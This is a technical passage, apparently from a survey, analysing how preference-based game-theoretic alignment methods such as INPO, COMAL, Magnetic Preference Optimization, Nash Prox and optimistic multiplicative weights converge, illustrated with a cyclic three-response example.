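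The saving matters when running the judge takes a lot of compute. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and used a tournament to find a winner and a loser, which takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. However, a winner and loser chosen this way aren't independent samples, so their training only approximates the exact update.

They prove that the average of the policies approaches π_τ's performance at a rate of 1/√T. For the latest policy, they prove that

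KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)),

with the same shrinking step size as Nash-MD. C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, where B bounds how far the logarithm of any policy's probability for a response can move from the reference's. Zhang and colleagues assume such a bound, but exact updates from the reference satisfy it automatically. Each update takes a weighted average of the old log-ratios and win rates divided by τ. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the log-ratios never exceed 1/τ in size, and C is 1.

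Liu and colleagues later proved a faster rate for the same update with a constant step size. If η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), then after k updates

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^k KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref).

This is linear convergence, so the distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round. *RSPO* (2025) gives a similar rate for a wider family of penalties. For the KL penalty, its update is the same as INPO's, except that the step size is labelled slightly differently.

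The loop converges if the step size η is small enough. In each round, the penalty pulls the policy toward π_τ by an amount proportional to η, while the drift away from it is proportional to η², so the pull is larger than the drift when η is small. The drift also shrinks as the policy approaches π_τ, where the penalty exactly offsets the differences in win rate. The policy can therefore converge to π_τ with a constant step size.

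Fully solving each round corresponds to a very long step, η = 1/τ, which sets the latest policy's exponent in the mixture to zero and moves the policy straight to the best reply in the regularized game. Minimizing the Online IPO loss completely before sampling new pairs has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues reject this greedy rule because consecutive policies can be far apart and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

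In the A, B, C example with τ = 0.1, one INPO round multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by about √((1 − 0.1η)² + 0.041η²).

| Step size η | Change in a small deviation per round |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | shrinks by 2% |
| 2 | shrinks by 10% |
| 4 | grows by 1% |
| 10 (full reply) | doubles |

All four rows have the same equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' theorem covers only step sizes up to 0.196, because it has to hold for every preference matrix and every distance from the equilibrium.

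Language-model training uses far longer nominal steps than the theorem allows. Following Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues fixed ητ at one third. In their setting with the stronger penalty, the nominal step η was 100 and τ was therefore about 0.0033. The theorem would allow a step of about 0.0067, which is 15,000 times shorter. Stopping each round early keeps the actual moves much smaller than the nominal step, but the theorem doesn't explain how such runs behave.

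### The price of a fixed reference

In the regularized game, π_τ scores at least one half against every policy μ. Rearranging the payoff gives a lower bound on its win rate in the original game:

P(π_τ ≻ μ) ≥ ½ − τ [ KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) ].

So π_τ still wins at least half the time against any policy that is at least as close to the reference, but more distant policies may beat it.

The formula for π_τ also gives the exact margin of each response. Taking its logarithm and averaging over π_τ to remove the normalizing constant leads to

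P(y ≻ π_τ) − ½ = τ [ log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) ].

The responses that beat the equilibrium are therefore those whose probability has risen most relative to the reference. Without the penalty, their probability would rise further.

With the starting policy as the reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.101. C's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.445, and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.395. C's margin is therefore 0.1 × (0.395 − 0.101) ≈ 0.029, which means C beats the equilibrium 53% of the time. The general lower bound is much looser here, since it guarantees the equilibrium a win rate of only 39% against a model that always answers C, while the actual rate is 47%.

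A smaller τ reduces this bias but slows convergence. The last two columns of the next table show how many rounds it takes for each theorem to guarantee a KL distance within 0.01 of π_τ, with the longest step that Liu and colleagues' theorem allows.

| τ | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Exploitability | Rounds, Nash-MD bound | Rounds, linear bound for INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.18, 0.47, 0.34) | 0.13 | 800 | 0 (starts closer than 0.01) |
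| 0.1 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 0.03 | 80,000 | 235 |
| 0.01 | (0.36, 0.27, 0.37) | 0.005 | 8,000,000 | 25,000 |

The linear bound is far better, but both grow in proportion to 1/τ² when τ is small. The longest allowed step is then about 2τ, and the pull per round is proportional to the step times τ.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation of this game, INPO converged as the theorem predicts, but not to the minimax winner. They object that such a policy lacks "robust alignment", their term for winning at least half the time against every opponent. Their method, COMAL, removes this bias by updating the reference policy.

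### When the judge is unreliable

The objection assumes that the preference matrix is correct. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty with cases where it isn't. A learned judge is likely to be most accurate on responses similar to its training data. If those came from the reference policy, training a policy far from the reference relies on predictions that nobody has checked. A developer may also want to keep the policy near a reference known to be safe.

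The penalty protects strongly against a judge's mistakes, but only if τ is large enough. Suppose the judge in the example mistakenly prefers a fifth response, E, which is gibberish, to each of A, B and C 60% of the time, and the reference writes E once in a million responses. The minimax winner for this judge always answers E. With τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium answers E about three times in a million. With τ = 0.01 the share is about 2%, and with τ = 0.005 it is over 99%.

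The penalty would suppress a rare response that deserves to win just as effectively as a rare one that the judge overrates. Response D from the earlier example beats A, B and C 51% of the time. If the reference gives D a probability of 1%, D becomes the most likely response only when τ is below about 0.0029.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a different argument for judging the equilibrium only against policies near the reference. It assumes that people have different utilities for responses and choose between them with Bradley–Terry noise. Apart from sampling error, the regularized equilibrium then achieves at least a fraction

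(2/β) · (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β))

of the best average utility available to any policy no further from the reference. Here β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. The fraction is 92% for β = 1 and 39% for β = 5. Utility beyond that distance doesn't count, so the guarantee is only as useful as the reference is good.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by training an 8-billion-parameter model using INPO with and without it. With a preference model as the judge, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 41.6% to 42.6%. With a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge, it raised the rate from 35.4% to 37.6%. A Bradley–Terry judge can't have cyclic preferences, so the larger gain must have a cause other than preventing cycles, such as less exploitation of the judge's errors. Three rounds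 of training would also leave little time for a cycle to develop.

### Learning the game from comparisons

The convergence theorems assume exact win rates, but a real learner has to estimate them from comparisons. The penalty can limit the effect of estimation errors. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the learner estimates the preferences, solves the regularized game defined by those estimates and plays the solution. The solution's exploitability in the true regularized game is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error.

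A simplified version of the argument shows where the square comes from. Let ε be the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against the learner's policy π̂. Let X be π̂'s exploitability in the true regularized game, and let d be the sum of absolute differences between π̂ and its strongest opponent.

1. According to the estimate, π̂ scores at least one half against this opponent. X is therefore no larger than the estimate's error in that contest.
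2. The estimate makes no error when π̂ plays itself, since any policy ties with itself. Moving the opponent a distance d away from π̂ introduces an error of at most εd, so X ≤ εd.
3. The KL penalty is curved, so a distant opponent can only be the strongest one if it gains a lot. This gives X ≥ τd²/2.
4. Combining the two inequalities gives X ≤ 2ε²/τ.

With τ = 0.1 and an error of one percentage point, the exploitability is at most 0.002, compared with 0.01 in the original game. Squaring the error gives a lower bound on exploitability than the original game's only if ε is less than τ/2. The argument works for any penalty with enough curvature, not just KL. Lee and colleagues use it to prove that the total exploitability over T rounds grows only as a power of log T if the comparisons cover the relevant features of the responses well enough.

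For the KL penalty, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) had already proved total regret of order log T under general preferences, improving on the earlier best of order √T. The learner plays the policy that looks best on the data so far, with no extra incentive to explore. This works because every candidate for the optimal policy stays within a bounded ratio of the reference, so ordinary sampling eventually covers every response that matters.

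That ratio can be as large as e^(1/τ), or about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 10⁴³ for τ = 0.01. A response can therefore be common at the equilibrium and almost absent from the samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which, for this reason, the number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, the paper's theorem implies that INPO has at least a 90% chance of making no real progress in the first 1.8 billion comparisons. Games this hard may be rare, but the result rules out a general guarantee that INPO learns efficiently when the penalty is weak.

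Their remedy, ENPO, adds a second policy, the explorer, which looks for opponents in parts of the game the data cover poorly. Each new pair contains one response from the explorer and one from an earlier version of the trained policy. The loss also rewards the trained policy for giving high probability to its own recent samples, which keeps the exploration from destabilizing it. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ without fitting a separate preference model. A variant with a more demanding exploration step achieves a total of order log T. For language models, they replace the search for the explorer with an approximation that needs less compute. This version outperformed their baselines on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same amount of compute.

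## COMAL, Magnetic Preference Optimization and Nash Prox, which move the reference slowly

With a fixed reference policy, training can converge, but some responses may still beat the final policy. If the reference follows the model in every round, the policy may cycle forever. COMAL, Magnetic Preference Optimization and Nash Prox move the reference slowly enough for the policy to converge, or nearly converge, before the reference moves again.

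### Two loops

COMAL, from Liu and colleagues, puts one loop inside another:

1. Keep the reference fixed and train the policy until it is close to the equilibrium of the regularized game.
2. Make this policy the new reference and go back to step 1.

During step 1, the opponent is always the latest policy, while the reference stays fixed. Any method that converges in the regularized game works for this step, and Liu and colleagues use INPO.

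The penalty pulls each inner solution towards the reference, but if the outer loop settles, the policy and the reference become the same and the penalty no longer affects where the equilibrium lies. The penalty strength τ therefore doesn't have to shrink over time, as it would with a fixed reference. A developer can even change τ from round to round, because an exact outer step never moves the policy away from the minimax winner, whatever the value of τ.

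### A step measured against the new policy

Let π_t be the reference in outer round t, and π_{t+1} the equilibrium that the inner loop finds. The formula for the regularized equilibrium gives

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i) exp(P(i ≻ π_{t+1})/τ).

This is a multiplicative weights update with step size 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the equation, it can't be computed in one step, so the inner loop solves for it.

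Measuring win rates against the new policy, π_{t+1}, reverses the drift that makes iterative IPO spiral outward. Here m′ᵢ is response i's win rate against π_{t+1} minus one half, and Z′ is the normalizing constant Σ π_t(j) exp(m′ⱼ/τ).

1. The KL distance from the minimax winner π* changes by log Z′ − (1/τ) Σ π*(i) m′ᵢ. The sum is the minimax winner's win rate over π_{t+1} minus one half, so it is never negative.
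2. Solving the update for the old policy gives π_t(i) = Z′ π_{t+1}(i) exp(−m′ᵢ/τ). Adding this up over all responses gives 1/Z′ = Σ π_{t+1}(i) exp(−m′ᵢ/τ).
3. By Jensen's inequality, the right side is at least exp(−Σ π_{t+1}(i) m′ᵢ/τ). That equals 1, because π_{t+1} ties with itself. So Z′ is at most 1, and log Z′ is at most zero.

For iterative IPO, the same inequality gave a constant of at least 1, because the margins there averaged to zero under the old policy. Here they average to zero under the new one. Since log Z′ equals −KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), the result is

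KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

The guaranteed progress grows with the distance the reference moves. The table shows exact outer steps with τ = 0.1 in the A, B, C example. The last column shows ordinary multiplicative weights with the same step size of 10.

| Outer round | Policy (A, B, C) | Exploitability | KL from the minimax winner | KL under ordinary multiplicative weights |
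|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.24, 0.40) | 0.025 | 0.004 | 1.14 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.26, 0.36) | 0.007 | 0.0008 | 1.88 |

Close to the minimax winner, an ordinary step moves at right angles to the line from the winner to the old policy. The winner, the old policy and the new policy then form a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the new distance from the winner, so the step takes the policy farther away. The outer step of COMAL moves at right angles to the line from the winner to the new policy, which makes the old distance the hypotenuse and brings the policy closer. In the example, an ordinary step of size 10 multiplies a small deviation from the winner by 2.3, and the COMAL step divides it by 2.3.

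Optimization researchers call this the proximal point method, which dates to work by Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976. In 2004, Nemirovski described a version for games called the "conceptual prox-method". The name fits because each step requires solving another game, which may be as hard as the original. Perolat and colleagues applied the idea to games with hidden information in 2021. In 2022 they used it to train a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces.

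### What COMAL's theorem covers

Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last iterate converges to a minimax winner if the inner loop solves every game exactly. They also assume that some minimax winner gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. The proof has four steps:

1. The distance from this minimax winner never rises, so no response's probability can fall below a fixed floor. In the example, the floor is about 16% for A and C and 10% for B.
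2. The movements KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) add up to no more than the starting distance, so they must shrink to zero.
3. At a point where the movement stops, every response in use ties with the policy. Step 1 means that all responses are in use, so this point is itself a minimax winner.
4. The distance from that point can't rise either. Once the policy comes close to it, the policy stays close.

The assumption is weaker than the bound on log-probabilities that earlier proofs used, and Liu and colleagues call it mild. But it is strong for a language model, which usually gives every string nonzero probability. If the minimax winner uses every string, then each one, including gibberish, must win exactly half the time against it. A single string that loses to all the others would break the assumption.

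The method may still work when the assumption fails. Adding up the outer rounds, as in the regret argument for SPO, shows that response i beats the average of the first T new policies by a margin of at most τ log(1/π₁(i))/T, whichever responses the minimax winner uses. The last iterate can also converge. Suppose response D is available and has a 51% win rate over A, B and C. Each exact outer round then raises D's log-odds by at least 0.01/τ, so with τ = 0.1, D's probability goes from 1% to 99% in at most 92 outer rounds.

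### How long the two loops take

The theorem gives no rate for the outer loop, but in the example each exact outer round shrinks a small deviation by a fixed proportion that depends on τ. The next table combines this proportion with the inner-loop guarantee of Liu and colleagues. It lists the number of outer rounds needed to shrink a small deviation 100-fold, and the number of inner updates that guarantees a 10,000-fold drop in KL distance from the inner equilibrium. A 100-fold drop in a small deviation corresponds to a 10,000-fold drop in KL because KL grows with the square of the deviation.

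| τ | Outer rounds | Inner updates per outer round | Total inner updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 23 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 935 | 5,600 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 92,000 | 184,000 |

A strong penalty makes each inner game easy to solve, but the reference then moves only a short way in each outer step. Weakening the penalty lengthens the outer steps, but each one takes so many inner updates that the total number is far higher.

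In practice, the inner loop has to stop before it reaches the exact equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL still converges if the KL error in outer round t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. The constant is tiny, about 10⁻²⁴ in the A, B, C example. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing an error that small in the first round would take roughly 5,300 inner updates.

Their own simulation of the example used only 25 inner updates per outer round, with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, for 200 outer rounds. These updates cover only about half the distance to the inner equilibrium. Near the minimax winner, the deviation then shrinks by about 12% per outer round, compared with 57% when the inner problem is solved exactly. COMAL still reached the minimax winner, and no other method in the simulation did. This suggests that the accuracy condition comes more from the proof technique than from the method, at least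 in a game this small.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, arrive at the same two loops from magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022. The "magnet" is the reference policy, which attracts the trained policy. Each inner update maximizes

P(π ≻ π_k) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_k),

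where π_k is the latest policy. The solution is INPO's update with a step size of η/(1 + ητ), so in theory the inner loops of the two methods are the same.

The convergence guarantee for this loop is somewhat better, however. The KL distance from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per update, provided η is at most τ/L². L limits how fast win rates change as the opponent changes. For preferences it is at most one half, so the step size η can be as large as 4τ. In the example with τ = 0.1, that step size guarantees a distance below 0.01 after 59 updates, compared with 235 under Liu and colleagues' theorem.

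For the outer loop, Wang and colleagues prove that the reference gets closer to the nearest minimax winner in every round unless it already is one, and that the references converge to a minimax winner. Their theorem requires the first reference to give every response some probability, but doesn't require this of the minimax winner, so the theorem also applies to response D. Like COMAL's theorem, it gives no rate of convergence. The "linear convergence" in the paper's abstract refers to the inner loop.

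Two further results are meant to bring the theory closer to practice. One allows a fixed number of inner updates between refreshes, but in its proof that number grows without limit. The other shows that, for approximate solutions, the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N outer rounds. Its proof replaces the KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance and assumes a smooth penalty. KL isn't smooth in this sense, because its slope grows without bound as a probability approaches zero.

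### What happens when the opponent is frozen too

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues run on language models uses a different opponent from the one in their theory. According to their pseudocode, the current policy writes one response to each prompt and a frozen copy writes the other. The frozen copy is also the reference for the KL penalty. After a set number of iterations, the current policy replaces it as both opponent and reference.

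Between refreshes, the policy therefore maximizes P(π ≻ π_ref) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). The exact solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ),

with win rates against the old policy. This is the ordinary multiplicative weights update with step size 1/τ. In the A, B, C example with τ = 0.1, an exact version of the practical algorithm would follow the last column of the first table and spiral outward, while the theory describes the column next to it.

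Stopping the inner loop early doesn't change this. Because the opponent never moves, the win rates stay the same throughout the loop. After n exact inner updates with a constant η, the policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(s · P(y ≻ π_ref)), where s = (1 − (1 + ητ)⁻ⁿ)/τ.

More updates between refreshes only bring the step size s closer to 1/τ. Each refresh still completes a multiplicative weights update, and near a minimax winner that uses every response, an update of any size moves the policy farther from the winner. With the penalty strengths that Wang and colleagues used, 0.2 and 0.3, an exact inner solution would multiply a small deviation in the example by 1.45 and 1.22 per refresh. Their language-model runs had only three or four rounds, too few to show whether a spiral would develop.

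Wang and colleagues justify the design by saying that it uses less memory, since training needs only one extra model. They also cite Swamy and colleagues' result that one learner can play against itself. That result applies when the learner faces its own latest policy, but here it faces a policy up to one round old. To match the theory, the current policy could write both responses, with the frozen copy used only for the KL penalty. This small change would need no further model.

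### Why a developer might keep the original reference

COMAL and the theoretical version of Magnetic Preference Optimization remove the fixed reference's bias, but also its protection against a faulty judge. The judge wrongly prefers the gibberish response E 60% of the time. With a fixed reference and τ = 0.1, E rises only from one to about three in a million responses. If the reference moves, each exact outer round multiplies E's odds by at least e^(0.1/τ), or about 2.7, so E makes up more than half of the model's responses after at most 14 outer rounds.

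*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the proximal point method to reach the equilibrium of the regularized game, with a fixed reference and penalty τ. It adds a second penalty, with strength τ_prox, for moving away from a recent version of the trained policy. This second reference moves during training and only helps the policy reach that equilibrium. Its penalty vanishes once the policy stops moving, so the final policy keeps whatever bias and protection the original reference provides.

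INPO already converges to this target when its steps are small enough, but the proof assumes that the update can set each response's probability directly. Tiapkin and colleagues study gradient steps on a model's parameters, and the payoff is not a concave function of those parameters.

### Why plain self-play may need a strong penalty

Tiapkin and colleagues begin with plain self-play by policy gradient, the update that Online IPO follows on average. They show that if the gradient estimate uses both responses in each pair, the self-play and Online IPO updates match on every sample, up to scaling and clipping. Their results for self-play therefore also apply to Online IPO.

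They prove that plain self-play converges to the regularized equilibrium if τm ≥ G². The constant G measures how far the policy can move when the parameters change by a given amount, and m sets a minimum size for the gradient when the policy is far from the equilibrium. With exact gradients, exploitability in the regularized game then falls by at least a fixed proportion per update.

The condition arises because the target moves. In ordinary optimization, a gradient step lowers a loss that stays the same. In self-play, every step also changes the opponent:

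1. The step improves the policy's payoff against the old opponent.
2. The new policy then becomes the opponent, which changes both its own payoff and the payoff of the best reply.
3. Exploitability is the gap between those two payoffs. The change of opponent can widen it by up to half the distance the policy moved, multiplied by the distance from the new policy to its best reply.
4. The KL penalty limits how far away the best reply can be. If τ is small, the best reply can be far away, and the loss in step 3 may outweigh the gain in step 1.

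Sampling noise makes this worse, because it moves the policy even when the average gradient is zero. To compensate, the proof uses batches that grow in proportion to the number of updates so far.

The appendix gives explicit constants for a model that stores one score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. With these constants and the A, B, C starting policy as the reference, the guarantee requires τ to be about 30 or more. The equilibrium would then be almost identical to the reference, so the guarantee covers only games in which there is hardly anything to learn. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether small penalties cause instability or whether a better proof could drop the condition. No such condition is necessary when an update can set the probabilities directly, which is a reason to suspect that the condition comes from the proof method.

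### How the second penalty helps

Adding τ_prox regularizes each inner game more strongly without changing the final target. The two penalties together equal a single penalty of strength τ + τ_prox for diverging from a geometric mixture of the original reference and the recent policy. If τ_prox is large enough, the inner game meets the condition for plain self-play, whatever τ is.

The drawback is slower outer progress. If the inner solutions are exact, the theorem guarantees that every outer round divides the KL distance from the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + τ/(2τ_prox). Tiapkin and colleagues set τ_prox to 10τ in their experiments, so the guaranteed factor is only 1.05. The actual factor can be much larger when preferences are cyclic. In the A, B, C example with τ = 0.01 and τ_prox = 0.1, a round near the equilibrium divides the distance by about 5.6, because the rotation now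 helps move the policy toward the equilibrium.

The complete method, with sampled comparisons and approximate inner solutions, provably converges for every τ up to 1. In the single-prompt softmax case, reaching an exploitability of ε in the regularized game takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε and a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With many prompts, and under extra assumptions about the network, these become 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ respectively.

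These rates leave out constants that depend on τ and can be enormous. In the softmax case with τ = 0.01, the proof requires a τ_prox of more than 10¹⁰⁰, which would keep the policy almost fixed. The theorem therefore shows that the second penalty removes the requirement on τ in principle, but it doesn't explain why a τ_prox of 0.1 should work.

### The moving average in Nash Prox

Nash Prox is the practical version. It uses an IPO-style squared loss with two log-ratios, one to the original reference and one to the recent policy. Instead of replacing the recent policy every few hundred updates, it changes that policy's parameters a little after each update:

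θ_recent ← (1 − κ) θ_recent + κ θ.

Setting κ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 100 gradient steps per outer round. Deep reinforcement learning has long used such averages to stabilize training. Tiapkin and colleagues also decrease κ over time, so the recent policy changes more and more slowly.

The theorem covers sudden replacement of the reference, not the moving average. In the A, B, C example, though, the policy also spirals inward with a moving average over log-probabilities, at least when it is close to the minimax winner, there is no penalty for leaving the original reference, and the mirror descent steps are very short. This holds for every positive τ_prox and every averaging speed, although a slow average makes the spiral slow.

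### The bandit experiment

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on randomly generated preference games. Each "prompt" was a random 2 × 2 matrix that determined the preferences among 100 responses. In general, no Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences. A small neural network mapped the matrix to a probability for each response. The reference was uniform, and τ was 0.01. With these settings, no response can beat the regularized equilibrium by more than about 4.6 percentage points, so the fixed reference introduces little bias.

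The experiments compared Nash Prox with Online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and the extragradient method EGPO, tuning each method's learning rate and averaging results over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox ended with the lowest exploitability in the regularized game. Online DPO diverged, as expected, since it isn't designed to solve this game. Exploitability rose at some points during training for all four baselines.

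In separate runs, updating the recent policy gradually worked better than updating it suddenly every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The declining κ performed as well as the best fixed value and was less sensitive to tuning.

A policy can converge without improving on every measure at every step. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the rises in the baselines' exploitability as direct evidence that plain self-play needs its condition on τ. In the first table above, the second outer round cut the KL distance by a factor of five but barely lowered the exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors test by Tiapkin and colleagues, with τ = 0.01 and both exact and noisy gradients, exploitability rose at times for all three methods, including Nash Prox, although Nash Prox and EGPO followed steadier paths than Online IPO. EGPO did better early in training, and Nash Prox later. The experiments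 support the claim that a slowly moving second reference steadies training, but they don't show that Online IPO would fail to converge without one.

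## Optimistic and extragradient methods, which look one step ahead

COMAL's exact outer step converges because it uses win rates against the new policy, but finding that policy requires solving another game. Extragradient and optimistic methods instead use win rates against a guess at the new policy, so each round takes one or two ordinary updates. If the steps are short enough, these methods reverse the outward drift of iterative IPO.

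### A trial step before the real one

An extragradient round has two steps:

1. Take an ordinary multiplicative weights step from the latest policy, π_t, to a trial policy, π̂_t.
2. Go back to π_t and update it with win rates against the trial policy: π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i) exp(η P(i ≻ π̂_t)).

In the A, B, C example with a step size of 1, the trial step moves the policy from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). Iterative IPO would stop there. Against this trial policy, A scores 0.412, B scores 0.434 and C scores 0.638. Updating the starting policy with these scores gives (0.184, 0.470, 0.346). This reduces the KL distance from the minimax winner from 0.1220 to 0.1175, whereas the trial step alone raises it to 0.1267.

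The fall and the rise are almost the same size, for a reason. In both cases, the KL distance changes by the logarithm of the normalizing constant, which for extragradient is Σ π_t(i) exp(η m̂ᵢ). Here m̂ᵢ is response i's win rate against the trial policy, minus one half. Let V be the variance of the margins against π_t. For short steps, two effects matter:

- The spread of the margins adds about η²V/2. This is the whole of the plain update's drift.
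- The trial policy beats π_t by a margin of about ηV, so the responses of π_t have an average margin of −ηV against it. This contributes −η²V.

The total is −η²V/2. In the example, V is 0.0091, so the plain step should increase the distance by about 0.0046 and the extragradient step should reduce it by about the same amount.

### Predicting the next win rates

The trial step is costly for a language model, because the trial policy has to write responses of its own and the judge has to compare them. The optimistic update avoids this by extrapolating. If a response's margin went from m_{t−1} to m_t, the update assumes that it will change by the same amount again, which gives a prediction of 2m_t − m_{t−1}:

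π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i) exp(η (2m_t(i) − m_{t−1}(i))).

The first round has no earlier margin to compare with, so the update is an ordinary one and the KL distance rises to 0.1267. In the second round, the predicted margins are −0.066 for A, −0.092 for B and 0.136 for C, and the distance falls to 0.1230.

Popov proposed this kind of update in 1980, in a form that looks more like extragradient. The trial step reuses the win rates from the previous round's trial policy, so each round needs only one new set of comparisons. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) shows that the two forms are equivalent.

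Extrapolation makes each individual round noisier. If the estimation errors in two rounds are independent and equally large, the prediction has five times the variance of one estimate. Most of the extra noise cancels in the next round, because each error is multiplied by 2 in one round and by −1 in the next.

The next table shows the factor by which one round multiplies a small deviation from the minimax winner in the example. For the optimistic update, this is the long-run factor per round. The last column is COMAL's exact outer step, with step size 1/τ.

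| Step size | Plain | Extragradient | Optimistic | Exact outer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.43 |

Only the exact step works at every step size. The optimistic update starts to spiral outward at a step size of about 2.8, and extragradient at about 4.8. At a step size of 10, both are worse than the plain update, because their guesses about the next policy are so inaccurate that correcting for them does harm.

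### What is proved about the final policy

Korpelevich introduced the extragradient method in 1976 and proved that its last iterate converges for smooth games in which each player's problem is convex, if the step size is below 1/L. Here L is an upper bound on how fast the players' gradients change as the policies change. Popov proved the same for the optimistic method with step sizes below 1/(3L). Both theorems apply to versions that add a multiple of the win rates to the probabilities and then project the result onto the set of valid distributions. That projection is impractical for a language model, whose distribution covers every possible text.

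The multiplicative versions are harder to analyse. An additive method stops moving only at an equilibrium, but a multiplicative method may also slow down when a response's probability is close to zero, because even a large relative increase then hardly changes the policy. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2018 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Wei and coauthors later proved a linear rate under the same assumption, with constants that depend on the game.

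Uniqueness is a strong assumption for text. If the minimax winner uses a response that has an interchangeable paraphrase, the two can split their probability in any proportion, and each split gives a different minimax winner. Orabona's theorem shows, without assuming uniqueness, that the last iterate converges to some equilibrium from any start that gives every option positive probability, if the step size is below 1/(3L). For preference games, L is at most one half in the norm that the proof uses, so any step size below 2/3 works. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate. The key step in the proof, which ChatGPT helped to find, shows that the iterates can't get stuck where a response that should have more probability has almost none.

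Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the duality gap in preference games shrinks linearly after an initial phase, provided that some minimax winner gives every response positive probability. The minimax winner need not be unique. They show that the probabilities of responses that have become extremely rare grow exponentially. But the full-support condition is as hard for a language model to meet as it is in COMAL's theorem.

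### Why the last iterate can be slow

Linear convergence may still be too slow to be useful. With response D in the game, always answering D is the only minimax winner, so the theorem by Wei and coauthors applies. But D beats A, B and C so narrowly that it takes over about as slowly as under iterative IPO.

Convergence can be far slower when the equilibrium is mixed. In 2024, Cai and coauthors proved that no single convergence rate for the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights holds in all games. For any number of rounds, they found a game with two options per player in which the duality gap after that many rounds is still above a fixed constant.

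*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) analyzes games with a unique equilibrium that uses every option. It shows that, for short enough steps, each round lowers the KL distance by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4, where V is again the variance of the margins under the current policy. The method is therefore slow when V is small, which happens when almost all the probability is on one response, even if that response is a poor choice.

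In the example, V is 0.0091 at the starting policy but only 0.00016 at a policy that answers B 99.9% of the time and divides the rest about equally between A and C. A short step from the second policy therefore makes about a sixtieth of the progress, even though that policy is much farther from the minimax winner. If the equilibrium gives some option very little probability, the method spends much of its time in regions where progress is slow.

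Lazarsfeld and colleagues turn this into a convergence rate. If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the guaranteed speed falls exponentially in 1/δ. They also construct games with a matching lower bound, so a better proof can't remove this dependence. In the A, B, C game, δ is 3/11, which is not especially small, but with a uniform start and the longest step their theorem allows, about 0.006, the bound guarantees that the KL distance halves only after about 20 trillion rounds. Close to the minimax winner, the distance actually halves about every 480,000 rounds at this step size, and far faster with longer steps.

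These lower bounds use games with two options per player, and a preference matrix with two responses has a mixed minimax winner only if the responses tie. But four responses are enough to copy any of the hard games:

1. Let u(i, j) be the first player's payoff, between −1 and 1, when the players choose options i and j.
2. Create one response for each pair (i, j), and let the judge prefer (i, j) to (i′, j′) with probability ½ + (u(i, j′) − u(i′, j))/4. Swapping the two responses gives one minus this probability, as a preference matrix requires.
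3. Start from a policy that picks i and j independently. Each response's margin is then the sum of a part that depends on i and a part that depends on j, so the update keeps the two choices independent.
4. The distributions of i and j follow the optimistic update of the original game, with a quarter of the step size. The policy's exploitability is a quarter of the original duality gap.

The last iterate can therefore converge slowly in preference games too. In some games, either the initial phase in the theorem by Chen, Zhou and Du must also become arbitrarily long, or the rate must become arbitrarily slow.

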